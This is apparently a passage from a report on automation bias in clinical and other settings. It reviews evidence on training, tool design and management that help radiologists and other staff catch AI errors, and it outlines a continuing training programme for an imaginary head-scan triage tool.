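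According to Sellier (2019), the games combine a warning about the bias, an explanation of which way it pushes people, feedback, and extensive coaching. An awareness lecture can include the warning and the explanation, but it doesn't give a radiologist feedback on a mistake she has just made or a chance to try again. Morewedge and colleagues found that the games, which provided this personal feedback and practice, had larger effects than videos. Because they compared whole games with whole videos, their result does not show how much the feedback contributed. Games may also hold people's attention better.

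Sellier's team tested whether training carried over to a decision that students did not connect with the training. Business students played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias either before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses. The case, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, asks whether a racing team should enter a race. The story and the possible winnings tempt people to go ahead, but the data show that the engine is almost certain to fail. Students who had already played the game were more likely to withdraw. An unannounced test is much closer to real work than a questionnaire, though PsyPost notes that the result comes from a single field experiment and needs replication.

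Training effects have lasted longer in laboratory studies. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found 12 studies that tested debiasing at least two weeks after training or in a realistic new setting. Most of the studies of training games found that the benefit lasted, typically for eight to twelve weeks, and that games worked better than videos. But the studies largely tested the same biases with similar methods, and only one tested transfer to a realistic setting. The paper concludes that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

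The review covered 14 biases, but automation bias was not among them. There is reason to expect automation bias to return faster, because a reviewer accepts correct AI output dozens of times a day, and each time the game's lesson can seem a little less necessary. A student who has played the game may go weeks without making a decision that resembles the racing case.

### Which skills fade fastest, and what a second session adds

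*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how much people lose when they do not use what they have learned. Performance was about 0.1 standard deviations lower within a day of training and about 1.4 lower after more than a year without use. The larger drop would leave an average trainee performing worse than about 92% of a newly trained group. People lost less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks that reward speed than on tasks that reward accuracy.

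Checking an AI's output is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so it is one of the skills that fade faster. A radiologist keeps reading scans after a course, but she may rarely find and correct an error in the software's output. The decay figures apply better to that part of her work than to reading scans in general.

A second training session can have a lasting benefit that doesn't show at first. In an experiment that Korteling and colleagues review, people played a debiasing game either once or twice, with 10 to 12 days between sessions. Those who played twice did no better than the others straight after training, but they did better twelve weeks later. A hospital that evaluates its course only on the day of training could therefore miss the benefit of a second session.

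Other experiments in the review gave less clear results. In one, a second session reduced people's tendency to see themselves as less biased than others, but the advantage had disappeared after eight weeks. People who played twice also got more practice, so any benefit could come from that rather than from spacing the sessions. Research on memory has long found that people remember material for longer when they spread the same amount of study over several days. Two short sessions are therefore a sensible choice over one long one, although nobody has shown that spacing has the same benefit for catching an AI's errors.

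### What happened to unaided colonoscopy

A reviewer who loses her unaided skill may reject a wrong output without finding the right answer, as the Estonian pupils did with their puzzles. A refresher on automation bias would not restore that skill.

Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

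| Examinations without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After the introduction of AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The 6.0-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If it reflects a real loss, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

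The fall in adenoma detection may not reflect a real loss of skill. Sánchez points out that the researchers did not assign examinations at random, and that differences between patients, the season or a longer trend could explain the fall. For example, doctors might have kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, leaving patients with fewer growths for the unaided examinations. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for factors the researchers recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

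Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have become less able. Someone used to seeing the software's marks may still have the skill but search less carefully when the software is off, just as the German staff may have kept an ability they did not use. The study does not separate this from a loss of skill. The difference matters because practice can rebuild a lost skill, while a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need more time or a different routine.

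Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic whose AI is always running could therefore find adenomas in considerably more patients than it did before adopting AI, even if its doctors' unaided detection fell by six points. That loss would matter on days when the system is unavailable, and possibly for growths that the system fails to mark, though the Polish study did not examine those.

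Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they discussed news items with an AI. The conversations reduced their belief in false items but built no lasting ability to spot them alone. Since no group did the same task without AI, the study cannot show whether the AI hindered their learning or four weeks was too short to learn. A trainee radiologist who always sees the software's marks first could similarly fail to learn to read scans alone, but she also has teachers and thousands of cases to learn from.

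### Pilots and their simulator checks

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than medicine. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a 2024 paper, treats the autopilot as the main precedent. Autopilots have improved safety and relieved pilots of the constant attention that made long flights tiring.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This fits the finding by Arthur and colleagues that cognitive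 skills fade faster than physical ones, although the study was small and did not follow the pilots over time.

Recognising a failed instrument is close to what a reviewer of AI output has to do. If the comparison holds, a radiologist could stay skilled at handling images and writing reports while getting worse at noticing that something is wrong. Her colleagues would probably not see the decline in her everyday work.

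International standards require airline pilots to pass a proficiency check twice in any year throughout their careers. Two similar checks within four months of each other do not satisfy the rule, so an airline cannot hold both in a quiet month and leave its pilots unchecked for most of the year. Pilots do much of this work in simulators because they cannot practise an engine failure at take-off with passengers on board, and most will rarely or never experience one in service.

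For routine skills, the rules require a pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator. Hospitals could similarly let ordinary work maintain the skills that staff use every day and reserve simulated cases for failures they rarely see. They should be more careful about copying the intervals, because the six-month interval is an aviation rule, not a measurement of how quickly people stop catching a machine's errors.

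### How often should staff have a refresher?

Six months is a reasonable first guess for the interval between training sessions for AI reviewers, and a year looks too long. The German staff had lost about half of their gain after four months, and the yearly course at UC San Diego Health had no detectable benefit, however recently staff had taken it. But a shorter interval only helps if the training works. Giving the San Diego course every six months would probably have doubled its cost without improving results.

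The interval should also depend on how often staff meet each kind of error. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day for 200 days a year, or 10,000 scans a year.

| How often the software makes the error | Times she meets it in a year |
| --- | --- |
| Once in 100 scans | 100 |
| Once in 1,000 scans | 10 |
| Once in 10,000 scans | 1 |

A user of an AI system gets regular practice at catching common errors simply by doing her job, if someone tells her which ones she misses. She meets the rarest errors about once a year, so any practice on them has to come from training. Without feedback, even 100 encounters with an error may teach her little, so she needs refresher training on the common errors too.

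A hospital group with enough radiologists could measure how often practice is needed instead of guessing. It could randomly assign some radiologists to a short practice session every three months and others to one every six months. Just before each group's next session, it could compare how many wrong outputs each group accepts and how many correct ones each rejects.

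## What should be fixed in the tool and the workload rather than in the staff?

Only designers and managers can reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read, or stop the software from showing its answer before she has formed her own. Refresher training can't do either, however frequent it is. But redesigned tools have also had modest results. Many designs that help people resist wrong advice also lead them to ignore correct advice, and the most promising trial with doctors gave them new information about each case as well as a reason to think harder.

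### Is training the wrong remedy?

Critics of training argue that it treats a design fault as a personal failing. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on military AI, the policy group ARI calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that once a system is in service, it is largely too late to change the conditions for human oversight. Similarly, a radiologist cannot redesign her screen or send back a third of her cases, and if she misses a tumour, the hospital can cite her training certificate in its defence.

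A little knowledge of AI may make automation bias worse. Romeo and Conti (2025), who reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe an experiment in which 9,000 people identified aircraft with AI advice. Those with moderate knowledge of AI relied on the advice too much, while those with the most knowledge relied on it most appropriately. The experiment did not train anyone, so it is only a hint that a short course could leave people overconfident, but it is also an argument for longer courses.

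Even a better tool needs users who understand it and know when to override it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the example of Boeing's 737 Max in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Boeing added software to keep the plane stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override the software, but Boeing had not explained the change to them properly, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

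Some design changes are also little more than awareness training delivered on a screen. When Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 because drivers were misusing a driver-assistance feature, it issued a software update with more prominent alerts. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without training, that drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and that the update's effect was still unclear.

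Each side is right about different causes, since a radiologist needs both training in where the software fails and enough time to check it. But the critics have the better case for giving staff more time first. A trained radiologist with no time to check cannot use what she has learned, whereas an untrained one with enough time can at least read the scan with her ordinary medical skill.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

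The best evidence that changing the tool helps doctors comes from a successor to the Pakistani trial. In the earlier trial, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when the advice they received was flawed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six fictional cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

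One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models would each generate a confidence score for the recommendation, and the average would set the light's colour.

| Average confidence | Light |
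| --- | --- |
| Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Red |
| Above its usual accuracy, but under 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

Suppose ChatGPT is right 85% of the time. If the three models rate a recommendation at 90%, 70% and 60%, the average is 73% and the light is red. If two models rate it at 100% and the third at 60%, the average is 87% and the light is orange. The light may therefore not turn red when only one model detects an error.

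The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it does not show whether the physicians rejected more wrong advice or made better use of correct advice. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with flawed advice, it was about 15 points in those cases.

The researchers call the cues a nudge, which usually means a small change in how a choice is presented, but the light also gave physicians a second opinion on each recommendation. A physician who changed her diagnosis after seeing a red light may have thought harder, or may simply have followed the light instead of the recommendation. A third group, shown a light that meant "think carefully" on every case, would have helped to separate these explanations.

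A hospital might not care which explanation is right as long as the light also works on real errors, but it is uncertain whether it does. The researchers had planted the errors in this trial, and one of the planned raters was GPT-5.1, the model that produced the original recommendations. A model can probably detect a planted error more easily than a mistake it would make itself. Other models may make some of the same mistakes. If all three models are confident in a wrong diagnosis, the light turns orange or green, and the doctor has both the recommendation and the light as reasons to believe it.

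All 72 physicians had already received AI training, so the trial supports using such cues in addition to training but does not show that they can replace it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The software might wait before it displays an answer, display it only on request, or require the user to enter her own answer first. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that Romeo and Conti describe, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. They followed wrong advice less often with these three designs than with designs that explained the advice. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. But people trusted and liked the three designs less, so a hospital that lets its staff vote on the design may choose a less safe one.

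Deciding before seeing the AI's answer has other drawbacks. Romeo and Conti also describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but its errors influenced them more. When doctors decided first, they tended to stick to their own judgement if the AI disagreed, and to trust the AI too much later if it agreed.

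*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments on the timing of advice. Lay people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically in half of the cases. In the other half they had to press a key to see it, which they did only 27% of the time.

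People's overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or only on request. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse if they had to ask for its answer, mainly because they often did not ask. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance. They followed advice they had asked for more often than advice that appeared automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure.

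In the last experiment, 86 people made their own decision first in some of the cases, and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with them. The published percentages give these numbers of mistakes per 1,000 decisions:

| | Advice always shown | Advice shown only on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the AI's correct answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake unaided, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
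| All mistakes | 77 | 68 |

The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance. When correct advice contradicted people's first answer, they kept their wrong answer 41% of the time. Even so, they rejected correct advice less often overall than when it was always displayed, because most of their first answers were right without it.

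The 19 mistakes that people and the AI both made are more worrying. People who decided first repeated 28 of the AI's errors per 1,000 decisions, compared with 21 when the advice was always displayed. A system that alerts users only when they disagree with the AI gives no warning if a radiologist and her software both miss a tumour.

This experiment is weak evidence about automation bias in radiology, because its participants were not very prone to the bias. In cases the AI got wrong, they made the same mistake 26% of the time before seeing any advice and 28% of the time when the AI's answer was displayed. Wrong suggestions seemed to do far more harm in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so deciding before seeing the AI's answer might help more in that setting.

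Deciding first also takes time, since a radiologist has to read the whole scan before the software can help her. But she practises her unaided skill on every case, and the software cannot falsely reassure her before she has searched. That could reduce omission errors, which Skitka's briefing did not measurably change. Deciding first is impossible where the tool selects which cases reach a person, and impractical for an alarm that monitors a plant continuously.

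### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Designers can also change the wording of the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of doing this with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

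One group saw only the AI's advice, and a second also saw a reminder to verify it. A third saw the model's low-confidence words in red or pink, and a fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
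| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed. They also seemed to reduce the use of correct advice, though this could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two, and only on the logic questions. None of the designs significantly improved final accuracy.

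Highlighting, like Reviewer B's suspicion, could make staff less accurate with a tool that is usually right. If the AI were right in 90 of 100 disagreements and people followed its advice at the rates in the table, they would make the right choice 64 times with plain advice, about 70 times with the reminder and 53 times with highlighting.

The reminder's success is surprising, because the word "Verify" on every directive made no difference in Skitka's experiment. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and they had all answered alone first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed disclaimer over time, and a radiologist who sees the same sentence 50 times a day will probably stop reading it.

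Extra effort did not reliably lead to better decisions. On the bean question, withholding the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice but did not significantly improve their decisions about whether to follow it. People's confidence was also a poor guide. On the logic questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

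### Do explanations help?

Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining a tool's advice often makes the tool more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate, and can increase misplaced trust. Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to let people judge the advice for themselves. In one study Romeo and Conti describe, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with heatmaps showing which areas influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, although the overall differences between the groups were not significant. In another study, 41 people checked chemotherapy prescriptions, and four kinds of explanation did not significantly help them recognise wrong recommendations.

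A likely reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. A bright patch on a heatmap shows a radiologist where the software found something suspicious, but not whether the finding is correct. She may then look less carefully at the rest of the image.

Explanations can help if they make the answer easier to check. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI and explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. Their format also matters. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow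 wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may work better because a radiologist can find the step that does not fit the scan.

Not all of the 35 studies in the review tested explanations, and Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on the subject. Their conclusion is therefore better evidence that explanations often fail than that no explanation works. A hospital choosing software should check whether the explanations help its own radiologists find errors, and should not treat them as a safeguard just because the software provides them.

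### Time and caseload

A manager who wants staff to check more has to decide which work they will do less of. If a reviewer who handles 50 cases in an eight-hour day adds a three-minute check to each, she can finish only 38. If her caseload stays at 50, she will have to rush something else to fit the checks in.

AI can free up some of this time. In the Swedish screening trial, it reduced the reading workload by 44%. If a hospital fills all of the saved time with extra patients, it leaves none for checks. It could instead use some of that time to give staff longer for the readings in which the software is most likely to be wrong.

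Whether reviewers get the extra time before or after they see the AI's suggestion may also matter. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 participants. Those who had less time to decide after seeing the suggestion stayed closer to it, while those who had more time to look beforehand trusted their own judgement more. The effect varied with the task, and the countdown in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues did not increase the number of harmful errors. Careful checking therefore requires more time, but more time does not guarantee careful checking.

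### Accountability and the freedom to disagree

Telling people they are responsible has had disappointing results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested it with airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards, and the link may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

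Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Telling participants about the dashboard's possible errors significantly changed how thoroughly they checked its recommendations, but emphasising their responsibility did not. A form that makes the radiologist sign for the final decision therefore establishes who is to blame for a mistake, but is unlikely to make her check more.

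Blame can even encourage over-reliance. Suppose a radiologist thinks her own reading has a 60% chance of being right and the software's conflicting reading has a 40% chance. Her manager blames her twice as much for a mistake if she overruled the software as if she followed it. Her expected blame is then 0.6 for following the software (0.6 × 1) and 0.8 for overruling it (0.4 × 2), so she protects herself by accepting a reading she believes is probably wrong.

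It is fairer to hold staff accountable for how they reached a decision than for the outcome alone. A senior colleague could review a random sample of cases each month, including those in which the radiologist agreed with the software, and ask what she looked at before deciding and what it showed. Reviewing only the cases in which she overruled the software would teach her that agreement is safer. This proposal follows from the incentives, but these accountability experiments did not test it.

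Staff also need an easy way to disagree with the tool. In the emissions experiment, even a little extra work discouraged people from rejecting wrong values, so a radiologist should be able to flag a doubtful result with one click and explain it later.

### Two missile systems

The US military is an example of how an organisation can encourage or discourage over-reliance. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can launch defensive missiles without human input. According to Kahn and colleagues, the two services used them in very different ways.

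The Army's guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Critics said the training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews reason to trust it. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a wrongly identified target. The requirement for human approval did not protect the victims, because the person had learned to trust the system.

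The Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify each radar contact, even when AEGIS could do so automatically, and a training manual warned them that the identification equipment could malfunction. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

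The Patriot crews accepted wrong information and the Vincennes crew disregarded correct information, so moving authority from the machine to people does not by itself make a system safer. The comparison is too loose to show how much the Army's and Navy's policies contributed to these errors. The Army has a reason to prefer automation, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

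Still, the Patriot case shows why training and management are hard to separate. The Army chose the default mode and the drills, and both encouraged crews to trust the system. A hospital makes a similar choice if it sets its software to fill in the report before the radiologist has looked at the scan. A yearly lecture on automation bias would then have to counteract the effect of a setting that radiologists work with every day.

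### Who should fix which cause?

Most causes of over-reliance need more than one remedy, so the table shows who should act first. The evidence is strongest for practising on a tool's errors. Support for the management measures comes mostly from reasoning, because few of the experiments changed people's caseload, feedback or risk of blame in a real workplace.

| Cause of over-reliance | Who should act first | What to change |
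| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff do not know where the tool fails | Training | Let them practise on its errors, with feedback |
| Staff see the evidence but do not recognise the error | Training | Teach the task itself, including what a correct result looks like |
| The tool's answer influences their judgement | Tool design | Let them record their own answer first, where time allows |
| Doubtful outputs look the same as reliable ones | Tool design | Add a confidence signal and test it on the tool's real errors |
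| Checking an output takes too long | Tool design | Display the evidence next to the answer |
| Rejecting an output takes more effort than accepting it | Tool design | Make both equally easy |
| Other work competes for attention | Management | Include time for checks in the caseload |
| Staff rarely hear about the errors they missed | Management | Tell them which outputs were wrong |
| Staff risk more blame for overruling the tool than for following it | Management | Review both kinds of decision in the same way |
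| An update changes the tool's weaknesses | Management | Test the new version and tell staff what has changed before they use it |

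## What should a continuing programme contain?

A continuing programme should teach reviewers about the particular tool they use, give them regular practice on its failures and on working without it, and show them their own mistakes. It also needs a checking procedure, rules for disagreeing with the tool, and new training when the tool changes. Nobody seems to have tested all of this together, and support for the individual parts ranges from experiments to common sense.

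In the table, "direct" support means an experiment tested the component on people using a fallible aid. "Borrowed" support comes from another field. A "plausible" component addresses a known cause of over-reliance, but no experiment shows it works.

| Component | What staff do | Cause it addresses | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the system | Learn its intended use, error rates and blind spots | They do not know where the tool fails | Direct, with mixed results |
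| Drills | Work through cases with wrong advice and with missed problems | A reliable tool gives them little experience of failure | Direct, from small groups of students |
| Checking procedure | Consult named evidence before accepting an output | They check the wrong things, or look without taking them in | Direct for deciding first, otherwise plausible |
| Practice without the tool | Do the task alone, then see the answers | Unaided skill may fade | Borrowed, mainly from aviation |
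| Feedback | Go over their own accepted errors and wrong rejections | They rarely hear about their mistakes | Direct, from lay people |
| Rules for disagreement | Override, escalate and report | Accepting an output is easier than objecting to it | Plausible |
| Updates | Retrain when the model, the data or the task changes | Their knowledge goes out of date | Plausible |

The examples below use an imaginary triage tool that checks head scans for bleeding and moves the scans it flags to the top of the reading list. Each radiologist reads 1,000 head scans a year, of which 100 show a bleed. The tool misses 5% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, so each radiologist's yearly scans include five missed bleeds and 45 false flags.

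### Knowledge of the particular system

A radiologist needs a page about the specific tool she uses, with its version number, intended use, error rates and the name of someone to call, because she cannot learn from a general lesson on AI which bleeds her software misses. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025) recommends that users read the official labelling, because a tool may give inaccurate results outside its approved use. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) recommends model cards, which describe a model's development, capabilities and limitations. A supplier's figures may come from patients very different from the hospital's, so the hospital should add error rates from its own scans.

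A continuing programme needs to teach more than a system's overall error rate. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues, 2025) cites a British study in which stroke software had an error rate of 9% on CT angiograms (scans of the blood vessels). A radiologist who knows only that figure cannot tell whether to expect false alarms or missed findings, or in which patients.

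Users also need to understand the figures. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025) note that an accuracy score on a standard test may mean little to an ordinary user, and suggest simpler summaries. For the imaginary tool, "about one false flag a week and one missed bleed every eight working weeks" is easier to use than "95% sensitivity".

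There is direct evidence that this kind of knowledge helps. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people given descriptions of where an AI tended to fail made more accurate decisions with it on two tasks, one with reviews and one with birds. They overrode the AI more often where the descriptions warned of errors, but the more consistent change was that they relied on it more everywhere else, perhaps because errors confined to a few known groups made the rest of its output seem more reliable. The descriptions added little where people were accurate enough to find the errors themselves.

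This makes an incomplete list of blind spots risky. If the page warns about thin bleeds along the skull but not about bleeds near the brainstem, a radiologist may check the brainstem less carefully than she did before reading it. The page should therefore also list the kinds of scan that nobody has tested the tool on.

### Drills on wrong advice and on silence

The Berlin experiments suggest that practice on one kind of failure does little to prepare people for another, so the drills need both false flags and missed bleeds. They should include more missed bleeds, because a radiologist meets only five a year at work. She already meets 45 false flags a year, and she can learn from those if someone tells her which flags were false.

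Suppose she does a ten-scan drill in 11 months of the year, and each drill contains an average of three missed bleeds and one false flag. She would practise on 33 missed bleeds a year, more than six times as many as she meets at work. The tool should be right on the other six scans, so that someone who objects to everything does badly. The numbers should vary from month to month, or she will stop looking once she has found the third missed bleed.

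She should see the correct answer after each scan, and the drill should end with a reminder of the tool's true error rate.

A missing flag can also mean that the software never analysed the scan, for example because a connection failed. Staff should practise distinguishing unanalysed scans from those in which the software found nothing, since the two may look the same on the reading list.

### A checking procedure that names the evidence

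An instruction to "verify the output" leaves the radiologist to work out what to look at. A procedure for the imaginary tool could be more specific:

- Read the scan before opening the tool's marks.
- If there is no flag, look again at the places where the tool most often misses bleeds.
- If there is a flag, examine the same spot from another angle and compare it with any earlier scan.
- If your reading and the tool's still conflict, stop and ask a colleague before signing the report.

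The evidence has to be independent of the tool, so a heatmap from the same software does not count.

The sepsis review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends much the same steps: an independent first assessment, a structured search for contradictions, and a pause when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. These steps are expert advice, and no trial has tested them together. Experiments do support deciding before seeing the AI's advice. People who do so are less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to stick to their own mistakes.

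The wording of a check may matter more than the number of checks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think about an AI's plans and drafts. People were most accurate at judging whether the work contained errors when they had a prompt about assumptions. They were less accurate with both that prompt and a "what if" prompt, less accurate again with no prompt, and least accurate with the "what if" prompt alone. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and judging a draft differs from reading a scan. Still, a hospital should test its questions on a few radiologists before requiring everyone to answer them.

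A procedure can also turn into paperwork. The sepsis review describes an American quality measure under which a hospital fails a case if it misses any of several required steps. Critics say the measure draws attention away from the patient and towards documentation. Similarly, auditing whether radiologists ticked "checked the brainstem" encourages them to tick the box but doesn't show whether they looked. A supervisor learns more by opening the scan and asking the radiologist what the brainstem looked like.

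### Practice without the tool

A few times a year, each radiologist should read a set of scans without the tool, record her findings, and then see both the correct answers and what the tool would have flagged. This exercises the skill she needs to correct the tool's errors. Kotter and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Radiology, call for regular training to prevent deskilling but offer no data on whether it works. The colonoscopy study that suggested a loss of unaided skill did not test a remedy. The best precedent is the regular checks that pilots undergo.

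Switching the tool off for real patients raises an ethical problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that if a department reserves some X-rays for trainees to read without AI, those patients get only a human reading. They discuss hiding the AI's output from trainees but showing it to fully qualified colleagues as one option. That could work where a colleague already checks every trainee's report. Consultants sign their own reports, so it is safer for them to use stored scans from past patients. With a triage tool, the hospital also has to shuffle these scans, because their order would reveal which ones the AI had flagged.

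Trainees need far more unaided practice than consultants because they are still building the skill. Agarwal and colleagues think it may be reasonable to test junior trainees without AI before on-call work. They also worry that if AI sends abnormal X-rays straight to senior staff, trainees will see an unrepresentative mix and form a distorted idea of what is normal.

### Feedback on both kinds of mistake

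Radiologists should regularly see the scans on which they accepted a wrong AI output or rejected a right one. In the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, people became much harder to mislead when they saw the correct answers. A hospital can find some of these cases through later diagnoses and second readings, and create others by planting known errors.

Giving people feedback only on the errors they accepted would push them towards rejecting more advice. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people already rejected more correct than wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, also found more under-reliance than over-reliance. People missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, while it misled them in 1.7%. The paper cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be the more common problem across such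 systems. That may not be true of radiologists, who followed many wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

The numbers for any one person will be small. If each radiologist sees five bleeds in a year that the AI missed, someone who overlooks two of them is not demonstrably worse than someone who overlooks none. Supervisors should use the cases to discuss what happened, not to rank people. A ranking would also give staff a reason to hide their mistakes.

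### Rules for disagreeing with the tool

The rules for the imaginary tool could fit on half a page. Any radiologist may overrule the tool with one click and explain later. If she is unsure and delay could harm the patient, she phones a named second reader. If the tool starts to behave differently, she tells the person responsible for it, who has the authority to switch it off. Kitamura and colleagues similarly advise that users should know a tool's performance can suddenly get worse, and should have someone to alert when it does.

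The nearest working example is Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system described in the sepsis review. Trained nurses looked at each high-risk alert, checked the patient's records, contacted the bedside team and escalated the case to a physician. Patients got antibiotics sooner after the hospital introduced the system. This suggests clear roles help people act on alerts, but it is not evidence that they help people reject false alerts or notice missing ones.

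An escalation rule should also allow for chance. Suppose 12 radiologists use the imaginary tool and it misses 60 bleeds a year in total, a little over one a week. Even if nothing has changed, about one week in three will have two or more missed bleeds, so a rule that calls for an investigation after two would waste a lot of time. Five or more in a week would happen by chance only about once in three years, which is a much better reason to investigate. Since staff will not notice every missed bleed, the hospital should base the threshold on the number they normally report.

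### What should trigger retraining?

Scheduled retraining is not enough, because an update could make a refresher obsolete a week after staff take it. Kitamura and colleagues write that changes in patients, scanners and imaging protocols may also cause a tool to start producing unexpected results.

| Change | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A new version of the software | Test it on stored scans, then teach staff which errors have appeared or disappeared |
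| A new scanner or protocol | Measure the error rates again and use the new scans in drills |
| A new group of patients, such as children | Treat the tool as untested until someone has measured its errors on them |
| A new use, such as clearing normal scans instead of ordering the list | Repeat the induction, because the same error now has different consequences |
| A cluster of reported errors | Warn staff the same day and add the cases to the next drill |
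| A radiologist's return from a long absence | Give her a drill and an unaided session before she reads alone |

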